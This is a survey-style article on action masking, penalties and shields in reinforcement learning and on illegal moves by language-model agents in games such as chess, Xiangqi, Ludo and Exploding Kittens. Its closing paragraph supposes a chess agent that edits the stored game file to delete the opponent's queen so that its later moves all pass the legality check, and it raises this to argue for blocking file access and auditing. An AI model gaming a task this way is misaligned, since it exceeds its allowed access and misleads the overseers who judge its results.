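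Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, used a partly trained agent to advise new agents on defending a computer network. A bonus for following the advice had no noticeable effect. A mask based on the advice gave the new agents a strong start. When the advice was added directly to the training objective, agents reached the adviser's level by about episode 20, compared with episode 110 without advice.

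*OR-Gym* (2020) compares a mask, a penalty and a heuristic working alone on the task of packing virtual machines onto servers. The masked agent scored −511 and the heuristic −556. The agent with a penalty scored −1,040 because it learned to break a rule as quickly as possible, which lost it 1,000 points and ended the episode. Until it could pack well, continuing only added losses before the same penalty. *Learning to Recharge* (2023) reports a similar effect in simulated drones, where crashing was the best strategy for agents that couldn't yet complete their task and lacked the strictest mask.

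Of these comparisons, only *Learning to Recharge* counts violations. It tracks the rate of crashes and broken constraints during training and concludes that more masking makes the drones safer, but it compares masks only with one another. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also counts violations. It turns human strategies for *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* into rules, such as keeping the paddle near the ball, and enforces them with either an override or a penalty. The override replaces a choice that would break a rule with the agent's next-best choice. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, this has the same effect as a mask, so the experiment can't distinguish overrides from masks. The puzzle experiments by Han and colleagues measure violations the same way for masks and penalties, but don't include a rule of thumb.

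No study seems to test masking, heuristic guidance and reward shaping on the same task with the same violation measure. Heuristics can therefore be ranked against the other methods only by comparing results from different tasks, and most of those results are rewards. A direct test would have to count violations of the true rule separately from disagreements with the heuristic. Otherwise, a mask that perfectly enforces a faulty heuristic would score zero violations even when the agent breaks the true rule.

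## Experiments that take the mask away after training

An agent with a correct mask never executes a forbidden action, whether or not it has learned the rule. Researchers can check whether it has learned the rule by training it with the mask and testing it without one. In these tests, agents attempt many forbidden actions, but how much of the task they can still do ranges from most of it to almost none.

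### Harvesting without the mask

Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from their trained μRTS agents, which had earned 40 points on every map with it. The table gives averages over four seeds. The last column shows how many invalid units an agent would choose if it picked map squares at random for 200 steps, the maximum episode length.

| Map | Reward without mask | Invalid unit choices per episode | Invalid choices at random |
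|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 33.5 | 81 | 175 |
| 10×10 | 25.9 | 137 | 196 |
| 16×16 | 17.3 | 166 | 198 |
| 24×24 | 17.4 | 151 | 199 |

The agents had learned part of the rule. On the largest map, they chose a valid unit in about one step in four, compared with one in 288 for random choices. They could still harvest because the game ignores invalid orders, so each mistake wasted only a step. In a system that carries out forbidden actions, the same agent would have committed about 150 violations per episode.

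By contrast, penalised agents on the larger maps usually obeyed the rule but harvested almost nothing. On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 obeyed the rule more often and harvested more than the agents whose mask had been removed.

The way masked training updates scores may explain why agents still partly follow the rule without the mask, and why map size matters. Training raises the score of a good permitted action and leaves the scores of forbidden actions unchanged, so the good action also rises above the forbidden ones. Suppose only the worker's and the base's squares are permitted, all scores start at 0, and training raises the worker's score by 2.3 and lowers the base's by 2.3. With the mask, the agent picks the worker 99% of the time. Without it, the forbidden squares still have scores of 0, and the agent would pick one of them 58% of the time on the 4×4 map,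 which has 14, and 98% of the time on the 24×24 map, which has 574. A real network shares weights between states, so training changes the forbidden scores as well, and the agents on the largest map did better than this example predicts.

In a replication, *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, Hou and colleagues trained agents on the same task for twice as long, but the agents retained much less of their performance without the mask. Ordinary masked agents earned a little reward on the 4×4 map and none on the others. These agents had also been less stable than Huang and Ontañón's while the mask was on, so software differences may have contributed to the gap. Each study used four seeds, so it remains unclear how much of the task a masked agent can normally do without the mask.

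### Training the policy behind the mask

Hou and colleagues also tested two methods that prepare an agent to work without its mask. In both, the agent chooses actions with the mask on, but training updates the probabilities it would use without the mask.

One method is naive masking. Hou and colleagues prove that its update differs from the proper masked update by a single term:

naive update = masked update − average of [advantage ÷ probability of all permitted actions × gradient of the probability of all forbidden actions]

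The advantage is how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. The extra term makes forbidden actions less likely when the advantage is positive and more likely when it is negative. If the critic were perfectly accurate, the advantages in each state would average zero, and so would the term. In Huang and Ontañón's four-action example, where every action earns 1, a critic that predicted 1 would produce no update. What the agent learns about forbidden actions therefore depends on errors in the critic, such as estimates that lag behind an improving agent. In practice the method worked fairly well, and naively masked agents still earned about 30 points without the mask.

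The other method divides the chosen action's unmasked probability by the masked probability with which the agent chose it. If these are 0.05 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.1. When the ratio is this low, PPO's limit on policy changes cancels updates after bad outcomes but not after good ones, so training can only make the permitted action more likely. Agents trained this way earned the most reward without a mask, and their masked and unmasked probabilities grew closer during training.

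### The collapse in Craftax

Zabounidis and colleagues report that their masked agents failed completely in Craftax without the mask. Those with the hybrid network scored 45.6 with the oracle mask and −0.9 without it, and those with the other two networks also fell to −0.9. An achievement in Craftax is worth at least 1 point and each lost health point subtracts 0.1, so an agent that achieves nothing and loses nine health points scores −0.9.

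It is unclear whether these agents ran without a mask. The paper's text says the test was run without oracle masks, but the figure appears among the results for predicted masks. The masked-only agents had no trained predictor, which an appendix gives as the reason for their collapse. They may have had no mask, or one from an untrained predictor, whose output would be unrelated to the rules. Such a mask can block actions an agent needs, as false facts did in Syed's key-and-door task.

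The uniform scores give some support to the second possibility. All three networks scored −0.9, with a spread of 0.0 between seeds, although each seed played more than 10,000 episodes. An agent that wasted turns on frequent invalid actions should still collect something now and then, whereas one that a faulty mask kept from doing anything useful would get the same score every time.

If a faulty mask was used, −0.9 measures the harm done by that mask and can't be compared with the harvesting results. If no mask was used, the collapse resembles the one Hou and colleagues found and is far worse than Huang and Ontañón's. Removing the Craftax mask also does extra harm, because the mask had kept agents out of lava as well as blocking useless actions. A better test would permit every action and count the invalid choices, but Zabounidis and colleagues report no such count.

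### What the network learns about validity

Measurements inside the network give better evidence about what the masked agents learned. The last hidden layer turns each state into a list of numbers, called features, which the network uses to compute its action scores. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between the features of states where an action was valid and those of states where it was not. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets had the same pattern.

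In masked agents, the correlation stayed near 0.8 or higher throughout training, but in unmasked agents it fell to about 0.3 for the action of going down a staircase. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that a mask handles validity outside the network, so training doesn't push the network to distinguish a staircase from a corridor. An unmasked agent learns the distinction from its mistakes. Similar features also allow valid action suppression, but they do little harm while the mask is on.

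An agent may still be able to tell two states apart at a correlation of 0.8, because its scores may depend on the remaining differences. The unmasked probabilities are more direct evidence of whether it can. During the first 200 million steps, masked agents gave the staircase action a probability of roughly 30% to 50% in states where it was invalid. Without a mask, an agent with those probabilities would keep trying to descend staircases that were not there.

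### Training the network to predict validity

Zabounidis and colleagues propose a remedy called feasibility classification, which teaches the network the rule while the mask is still on:

1. The agent trains with PPO and the oracle mask as usual.
2. For each action, an extra output connected to the shared features estimates the probability that the action is valid.
3. The software compares these estimates with the oracle mask and adds the error to the training loss: total loss = PPO loss + λ × classification loss, with λ = 10.
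4. After training, the estimates replace the oracle mask. The agent may take only actions with an estimate above 0.5.

Most actions are obviously invalid at any moment, so easy cases would make up much of an ordinary loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct answer. The first version of the method instead uses the focal loss, −(1 − p)² log p. A case with p = 0.5 adds about 165 times as much to the focal loss as one with p = 0.9, compared with about 7 times as much to the ordinary loss.

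The second version, called KL-balanced, also gives each action a weight:

weight = probability of the action × |log of its probability under the oracle mask − log of its probability under the predicted mask|

A classification error therefore matters most when it affects an action the agent is likely to take. The table shows average returns in Craftax. The last three columns are for agents trained with both the oracle mask and the classifier.

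| Network | No mask in training or test | KL-balanced, oracle mask | KL-balanced, predicted mask | Focal, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 26.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 13.7 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 21.2 |

The KL-balanced version solves the problem of the missing oracle. Zabounidis and colleagues put its performance loss at 2% by comparing the hybrid network's 43.2 with the 43.9 of agents that never had a mask. But the loss is 11% compared with the same agents under the oracle mask.

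For the recurrent and hybrid networks, training without any mask led to about the same final return as the whole procedure. In a separate comparison, agents that trained with a classifier but no mask did as well under predicted masks as agents that trained with the oracle. The main benefit of masking during training is therefore faster learning. Engineers can also inspect the predicted mask and correct its mistakes.

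The classifiers were 99% accurate, but only 5 to 8 of Craftax's 43 actions are usually valid, so a classifier that called every action invalid would be right more than 80% of the time. If errors were independent and equally common for all actions, 99% accuracy would leave at least one error in 35% of masks. Some errors permit a forbidden action and others block a useful one. Zabounidis and colleagues report returns under predicted masks but not violations, so the results don't show how well a predicted mask enforces the rules.

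### Penalising the probability of a forbidden action

Another way to teach the rule is to act on the unmasked probabilities directly. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, apply this idea to a simulated workshop where jobs arrive at random and machines break down. The agent decides which job to advance, and a formal model of the workshop works out which choices are permitted. They add a term to the training loss:

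invalid-action loss = λ × sum of the probabilities of all forbidden actions

This term must use the probabilities from before masking, because masking sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero. Unlike a reward penalty, the term lowers the scores of all forbidden actions at once, before the agent has tried any of them.

Lassoued and colleagues expect the term to reduce the agent's reliance on the mask, but they report no test without the mask and no separate result for the term. On this point, they only compare training with and without an ordinary mask, and the masked agent learned more steadily and earned more reward. They also consider only some rules worth learning. An agent can benefit from knowing the order of operations in a job because that order is a fixed part of the task, but they leave breakdowns to the external mask because those are outside events.

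*Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing* (Doherty, Beghelli and Toni, 2026) uses a related loss for assigning data traffic to routes and frequencies in optical networks. Under heavy load, typically only 1% to 5% of about 200 actions are permitted. The added loss is −log μ, where μ, the "valid mass", is the total probability the policy gives to permitted actions before masking.

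The logarithm makes the most difference when the agent still puts most of its probability on forbidden actions. If P is the total probability of those actions, the sum used by Lassoued and colleagues pushes their scores down with a combined strength proportional to P(1 − P), while the logarithmic loss pushes with a strength proportional to P. When P is 99%, the logarithmic push is 100 times stronger for the same λ.

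Doherty and colleagues combined this loss with the ratio method from Hou and colleagues, and gave less weight to steps with very low valid mass. Their agents carried 3% to 4% more traffic than the best simple heuristic on two large networks. Training failed on both networks when they went back to ordinary masking. When they removed only the logarithmic loss, training collapsed late on one network and ended somewhat worse on the other. They kept the mask on in all their tests, so the results show that an agent can benefit from learning a rule even if a mask will always enforce it.

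A designer can also use valid mass to estimate, with the mask still on, how often the agent would choose forbidden actions without it. If the valid mass μ is 0.25 in some state, the unmasked agent would choose a forbidden action there three times out of four. The estimate covers only states that the agent reaches with the mask on, and the agent may reach others without it.

### What masked and penalised agents attend to

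*Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC* (Sayegh, Al Housseini et al., 2026) compares a masked agent with a penalised one in edge computing, where small computers along a road run software for passing vehicles. The agent assigns each request to a host computer or drops it. A host is forbidden if it doesn't have enough processor capacity, memory or disk space, or if the vehicle is due to move away from it.

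The masked agents reached a stable reward of about 280 after 500,000 training steps. The penalised agents needed 900,000 steps and reached 240 to 250. At first, up to 65% of the penalised agents' choices were invalid, but the rate fell to about 3%.

Sayegh and colleagues then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a decision. Inputs that determine whether a host is permitted, such as its free memory, accounted for 59.7% of the total influence in penalised agents and 51.9% in masked agents. The rest came from inputs that only affect how good a permitted host is, such as its distance.

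The difference is in the direction that the representational account predicts, but it is modest. By the paper's list, the first group makes up about 55% to 60% of the inputs, depending on the number of hosts, so an agent that gave every input equal influence would score about the same as the penalised agents. The result is therefore stronger evidence that masked agents give the constraints slightly less weight, and weaker evidence that penalised agents give them extra weight. An input can also influence a decision without the agent having learned the rule.

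Sayegh and colleagues reported no test without the mask, but they did change the conditions by splitting the same total capacity among more hosts or by adding vehicles. Under conditions close to those in training, masked agents accepted slightly more requests than penalised agents. With seven or more hosts, the masked agents' acceptance rate dropped sharply, while the penalised agents' rate declined gradually. Adding vehicles had a similar effect.

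The design implies that the mask was still on. If so, the masked agents must have chosen badly among the permitted hosts, for example by filling up one that a later request would need. Adding hosts also creates inputs and actions that never occurred in training, so the drop may have causes other than the agents ignoring capacity.

### When the mask can stay on

Software that can compute a mask at each of millions of training steps can usually compute it after deployment too, so there is little reason to remove the mask for a hard rule. A penalised agent that errs on 3% of decisions, like those in the edge-computing study, would attempt at least one forbidden action in 95% of runs of 100 independent decisions.

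Fading the mask out gradually helps performance but does not preserve the guarantee that the agent follows the rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested switching a shield off after 1,000 episodes and applying it with a steadily falling probability. The agents still did better than agents that had never had a shield, especially after gradual removal, because the shield had helped them find rare rewards early on. But only agents with an active shield never broke the rules.

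If a filter will stay on after training, the agent should also train with it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield added only at deployment can force an agent into safe but poor actions. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train with the same filter they will use afterwards. They experience its corrections and learn strategies that rarely trigger it.

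The case for keeping the mask after training is weaker when the information needed to compute it is available only during training. A simulator stores whether a door is locked, but a robot may have only a camera image. Zabounidis and colleagues see moving agents from simulation to physical machines as the main use for their predicted masks.

Uncertain perception can also make a filter too large to build in advance. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) assigns permitted actions to each set of states the agent might be in. With 10 possible classes there are about 1,000 such sets, and with 20 about a million. The researchers suggest computing permitted actions only for the sets that occur in operation, which makes it practical to keep the shield on.

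*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes another risk, that a mask can be available but wrong because its model does not match the real environment. Removing the mask would not help, because an agent trained with the same faulty model has had no chance to learn the correct rule.

Finally, a mask can fail during use, for example when a sensor stops working. The agent then acts on its unmasked probabilities. Without the mask, Huang and Ontañón's agents on the largest map would choose an invalid action at about three steps out of four. A system that relies on a mask therefore needs a safe response when the mask fails, such as stopping or handing control to a simpler program.

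## Game records of language-model agents: the share of failures that are illegal moves

A language model plays a game by writing its moves as text, so it can write an illegal move. The game program usually rejects an illegal move and, after a few rejections, ends the game as a loss. *AutoHarness*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition.

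The 78% figure comes from the 2025 contest on Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform where AI models compete. The paper gives neither the number of games nor the rule for forfeiting. Seven losses out of nine would round to 78%, and with so few losses the 95% confidence interval would run from 40% to 97%. The share also depends on how many retries the contest allowed. The figure is good evidence that illegal moves were a serious problem for this 2025 model, but it is not a precise estimate of the share of losses they caused.

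### Why preventing illegal moves adds fewer wins than the share implies

Suppose a model plays 100 games without draws. It wins 10 and loses 90, including 70 through illegal moves, which is 78% of its losses. If software now prevents illegal moves, those 70 games continue, but the model still has to win them. It won 10 of the 30 games that ended normally. At that rate it would win about 23 of the other 70, for a total of 33 wins rather than 80. In general,

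win rate without illegal moves = wins ÷ (wins + losses from other causes)

The table applies this formula to models that all owe 78% of their losses to illegal moves.

| Win rate before | Win rate after | If every such loss became a win |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 10% | 34% | 80% |
| 30% | 66% | 85% |
| 50% | 82% | 89% |

The formula assumes that the interrupted games would have gone like the others. If illegal moves are more common in difficult positions, the model would have won a smaller share of the interrupted games than of the others.

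In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), language models played chess against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. DeepSeek R1 won 7 of 31 games, drew 6 and lost 18, scoring 32.3% with a draw counted as half a win. It lost all 18 because it sent too many invalid replies or ran out of messages before making a move.

Kolasani and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write the final reply from suggestions by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 mini. This combination completed every game but scored 62.9%, below the 77% that the formula predicts when draws count as half. The comparison is an imperfect test of the formula because the added models may also have changed which legal moves the system chose.

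### Code that a model writes to check its own moves

Lou and colleagues tried to prevent illegal moves with a harness, the software that connects a model to its task. Programmers usually write one by hand for each game. Here, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the harness itself, in a repeated cycle:

1. The model reads a description of the game and writes two functions in Python. One proposes a random legal move for a given board, and the other checks whether a given move is legal.
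2. The software plays the proposed moves in ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps. It stops when the game rejects a move or the code crashes.
3. The model receives up to five of the failed steps with their error messages and rewrites the code. If the checker had approved the illegal move, the model revises both functions. If the checker had rejected it, the model revises only the function that proposes moves.
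4. The software keeps earlier versions in a tree and chooses which one to improve next. It favours versions with a high share of legal moves but sometimes tries others, in case a weaker version leads to a better one.
5. The cycle ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

This took an average of 14.5 rounds for the 32 games that Lou and colleagues later used for matches, and 64 rounds for chess. They had removed any list of available moves from the game text, so the code could not copy it.

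During a match, the language model chooses a move and the code checks it. If the code rejects the move, the model receives a warning and chooses again. This is a form of action replacement in which the model itself supplies the replacement. Like a learned mask, the code's check can be wrong.

### Legal in every test, but not in every game

According to the paper's abstract, the harness prevents all illegal moves in 145 games. This result comes from test runs of 1,000 steps with ten random seeds per game. But according to an appendix, when the model played 16 one-player games with the harness, 100% of its moves were legal in nine games and between 96.6% and 99.9% were legal in the other seven.

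Lou and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their method suggests a reason. The training runs use moves that the code itself proposes, and the test runs appear to do the same. If those moves are all legal, even a checker that approves everything would pass. In a match, the language model proposes the moves, and it may make mistakes that never appeared among the code's proposals, so the checker could not have learned from them.

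In a separate experiment, the code chose every move without the language model and made no illegal moves in any of the 16 games, which fits this explanation. The claim of 100% therefore seems to hold for moves proposed by the code, while the lower figures describe how well the checker filters the model's moves. The paper gives no such figures for two-player matches.

The harness still removed most illegal moves, but the effect on the reward varied widely:

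| Game | Legal moves, no harness | Legal moves, harness | Reward, no harness | Reward, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.325 | 0.782 |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.107 | 0.162 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% | 0.637 | 0.686 |
| Sokoban | 91.9% | 98.5% | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| Sudoku | 96.8% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Peg Jump, the reward more than doubled. In the Fifteen Puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, the model made far fewer illegal moves but still rarely came close to solving it. In Sudoku, the model already earned the full reward despite making some illegal moves.

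Across 16 two-player games, with 40 matches each, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the harness won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Flash with the harness won 64.8% of matches against Flash without it. Some of these wins may come from the opponents' illegal moves, since neither opponent had a harness.

### Chinese chess with and without a view of the board

The most recent record, from October 2026, covers stronger models. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduces XiangqiBench, a test with 119 endgames from Chinese chess. In each one, the model starts from a position in which it can force checkmate, and a strong chess program defends. Twelve models played each position three times in each of two settings, for 357 trials per model and setting.

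In the "sighted" setting, the model receives the current board and the list of legal moves after every move, and can try out sequences of moves on a copy of the board. In the "restricted" setting, it sees the board only once and must then track the position on its own. A model forfeits if it makes too many invalid attempts in one turn or repeatedly sends no command. The table shows the percentage of all trials that the model forfeited and the percentage it won.

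| Model | Forfeits, sighted | Forfeits, restricted | Wins, sighted | Wins, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 0.3% | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0.6% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 25.5% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 13.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 0% | 25.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
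| Mistral Large 3 | 1.1% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.8% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.2% | 25.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.8% | 31.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 23.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

Even the sighted forfeit count overstates the number of illegal moves, because 105 of the 117 forfeits came from missing commands and only 12 from invalid actions. Qwen 3.7 Max accounts for 91 of the 117, so at least 79 of its forfeits came from missing commands. In the restricted setting, 1,178 of 1,184 forfeits came from invalid actions.

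Invalid actions therefore caused 0.3% of failures in the sighted setting and 28% in the restricted one. The models' trouble in the restricted setting came from the instructions as well as the missing board. The instructions described the standard opening position, but the game started from an endgame. Of the moves that the software rejected on the first turn, 70.5% would have been legal only in the opening. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 each forfeited more than 300 trials before making a single move, so their 93.8% probably reflects the misleading instructions as much as their ability to track a position.

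In a follow-up, Chai and colleagues corrected the instructions and retested the two strongest models on positions that each had already solved at least once. Without board updates or tools, the share of attempted moves that the software rejected rose from 1.7% to 6.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.3% to 3.6% for GPT-5.5. Win rates fell slightly, from 48.3% to 41.7% for Gemini and from 39.7% to 38.1% for GPT-5.5. Under the same restrictions but with the original instructions, Gemini had won 20.0% of trials on these positions and GPT-5.5 had won 9.5%.

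The twelve models together won 178 of the 4,284 sighted trials, or 4.2%. A better legality check could have raised that to at most 6.9%, if every forfeit had become a win. In 76% of the failures, the model's own king was checkmated or its side was unable to move. Chai and colleagues found that models often started with the right move but went wrong later. When the model's first move was the one a chess program recommended, it still won only 13.9% of the time.

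### Format errors in ordinary chess

Kolasani and colleagues separate illegal moves from replies that the software can't read. Their December 2025 paper covers models released up to spring 2025. The model can ask to see the board, ask for the legal moves, or make a move, and has to use the exact command for each. Per 1,000 moves, the models averaged 123 replies with no recognisable command and 75 attempted illegal moves. Format errors made up 62% of the mistakes and illegal moves 38%.

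Kolasani and colleagues conclude that most failed games come from wrong commands rather than illegal moves. The counts per move support this, but their breakdown of failed games neither confirms nor refutes it, because its largest category, "too many wrong actions", combines the two kinds of error. A legality checker alone would not fix a reply that contains no move, so the harness also has to extract a move from the text or ask again.

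The overall figures differ sharply between reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and other models. The table averages results from the 44 models that scored above zero, with 30 games per model.

| Outcome of the game | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost through invalid replies or too many messages | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
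| Drawn | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Won | 45.4% | 0.7% |

The errors in the first row account for 100% of losses by reasoning models and about 96% of losses by the others. Reasoning models made these errors in a third as many games, even though their share is slightly higher. Both shares are high because an opponent that moves at random almost never delivers checkmate, which leaves few other ways to lose.

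A model could avoid invalid replies and still play chess badly. Qwen2.5-Max never lost through an invalid reply, but it drew 29 of its 30 games against the random player and won none. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, also never lost through an invalid reply, and it won all 48 of its games.

Access to the legal moves mattered more for some models than others. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the option to ask for them, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7% and o4-mini's from 95.0% to 86.7%. Both models used low reasoning effort and a standard text notation for the board. With 30 games per setting, the smaller drop could easily be due to chance.

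### Board and card games

*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, April 2026) tests whether language models can work out the legal moves in Ludo from the rules. In Ludo, players roll a die to race four pieces each around a board. Jain and Kumar tested six models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, on 480 prepared positions. The model must choose a piece to move without being told which pieces may legally move.

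DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose an illegal move in under 1% of positions, Qwen-Plus in 4%, Llama 4 Scout in 8%, Gemma 3 12B in 10% and Qwen 2.5 7B in about 40%. Qwen-Plus made almost no errors in most types of position, but it was wrong in 43% of those where a piece would overshoot the finish, which the rules forbid.

Each of the six models chose the same move in only 40% to 46% of positions as a program that looks two moves ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat followed the rules most reliably, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred to finish pieces, while DeepSeek-Chat preferred to bring new ones into play. The program is an imperfect standard, since it wins only 59% of games against a simple rule of thumb, but the result again suggests that following the rules and playing well are separate skills.

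Illegal moves nearly disappear when the model receives a list of legal moves and the format is simple. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) tested two language models on the card game *Exploding Kittens*, giving them the same information as specially trained agents and a list of the legal moves. Gemma-4-31B made 21 illegal choices in 135,319 decisions (0.016%), and Qwen3-30B made none. The software replaced each illegal choice with a random legal one.

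The language models still lost heavily. Against 20 trained agents, Gemma won 13.3% of 4,000 games and Qwen 10.5%. Even if each of Gemma's 21 illegal choices had led to a separate loss, they would explain only about 0.6% of its more than 3,400 losses.

The language models' poor timing of attack cards was a more important weakness. A player who owes extra turns can play an attack card to pass them all to the opponent and add two more, which Ananda Kumar calls the strongest move of its kind in the game. The trained agents used 31.9% of their attack cards this way, compared with 3.7% for Gemma and 0.6% for Qwen, even though the instructions stated the rule. A list of legal moves shows the model that it may play an attack card, but not when the card is most valuable.

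### Whether it helps to show a model its rejected move

Most harnesses leave the rejected move in the conversation, add an error message and prompt the model again. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether this makes a model less likely to repeat the move, using eight small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. Gumaan compared the probability of the failed move before and after giving the model the record of its failure.

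The effect depended on how likely the model originally was to choose the move. The percentages below show how often a failed move would be the model's top choice.

| Initial probability of the failed move | Before the record | After the record |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% |

In an analysis that was not part of the original plan, Gumaan found that the record reduced repetition of likely moves, which are the mistakes a model tends to make in a real game, but many repetitions remained. The record increased repetition of unlikely moves, apparently because writing a move into the conversation makes the model more likely to copy it.

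Among other changes to the harness, an instruction not to repeat failed moves had no measurable effect. Deleting the failed attempt and asking again worked worst in actual play. With this method, 94% of failed moves were exact repeats of earlier ones, compared with 72% when the failed attempt stayed in the conversation. Deleting the attempt restores the original prompt, and a model that always picks its most likely answer will then give the same answer again.

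Blocking moves that had already failed almost eliminated exact repeats, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79% because the models switched to other illegal moves. Such blocking resembles a mask built one forbidden action at a time, without the rule that would exclude the rest. The test of actual play covered only two of the small models, with eight episodes per game and harness.

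Larger models recover better from rejected moves. In XiangqiBench's sighted setting, where a rejection comes with the list of legal moves, 87.9% of rejected moves were followed by a legal move within the next three actions of the same turn. In the restricted setting, 38.9% were. The four strongest models recovered from at least 88% of rejections in both settings, while Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5% in the restricted setting. These figures do not isolate the effect of the error message, because Chai and colleagues never asked the models to try again without one.

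### The role of reinforcement learning

None of these studies used reinforcement learning to train its language models on the game they played. The records show how general-purpose models handle a new set of rules, so they are not directly comparable with violation rates from agents that learned a task by trial and error. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, but they disclose few details, as Kolasani and colleagues note. Training on other tasks may partly explain the lower error rate of reasoning models in chess.

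The trained *Exploding Kittens* agents learned the game by reinforcement learning. A mask excluded illegal moves from their 186 actions, so their reward needed no penalty for such moves. They earned 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a defeat.

Training that doesn't block illegal moves has to discourage them, for example with the fixed penalty that VAM uses in chess. RAGEN, a framework for training language models in tasks with many turns, adds a warning to the conversation after an invalid action. Gumaan tested two of RAGEN's standard models in Sokoban before any such training. After an illegal move and RAGEN's feedback, the typical probability of repeating the move rose by a factor of about 11 for the smaller model and 49 for the larger one. Training would therefore start with models that the feedback makes more likely to repeat an illegal move, at least for the moves that Gumaan selected.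 Gumaan lacked the computing time to test whether training changes this.

In a comparison of successive versions of another small model, OLMo 2, the tendency to repeat failed moves was already present after the initial training on text. Most of it disappeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. A later stage of reinforcement learning, with automatically checked answers, made almost no difference. However, none of these stages trained the model on the games.

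Lou and colleagues used a similar kind of penalty to search for better code instead of training a network. When the code chose every move itself, they scored each game as

score = 0 if the code makes an illegal move, otherwise 0.5 + 0.5 × reward

The reward runs from 0 to 1. A game played legally scores at least 0.5, even if the code achieves nothing, and a game with an illegal move always scores less. Playing well raises the score of a legal game, so doing nothing is not the best option. The resulting programs made no illegal moves in the 16 one-player games and averaged a reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Lou and colleagues did not try this on two-player games, where good play requires anticipating an opponent.

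### Rules that a legality checker cannot state

The checker in *AutoHarness* receives only the text of the current board and the proposed move, so it can't enforce a rule about earlier moves unless the board text includes them. In Chinese chess, for example, a player who gives perpetual check loses, so whether another check is allowed depends on the earlier moves as well as the current board.

Even a program with the full history can get such a rule wrong. A bug made XiangqiBench's software report "no check" in all 57,000 messages that gave the check status, which disabled the rule on perpetual check. Chai and colleagues later replayed the games and changed 20 trials from draws to wins, but they still had to simplify the official rules.

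Other rules depend on the meaning of what players say. Lou and colleagues left out nine games played in free text, such as *Mafia* and *Codenames*. A program can check whether a clue contains a forbidden word, but it can't reliably tell whether a player has hinted at that word in conversation.

The hardest rules to check concern how the agent wins. A chess agent that can run commands on the computer storing the game could edit the saved position to remove the opponent's queen, then continue with ordinary moves. Each of those moves would pass the legality check, so the agent's rate of illegal moves would be zero. A designer has to block access to the file to prevent this, and someone has to examine everything the agent did, not just the moves it submitted, to detect it.
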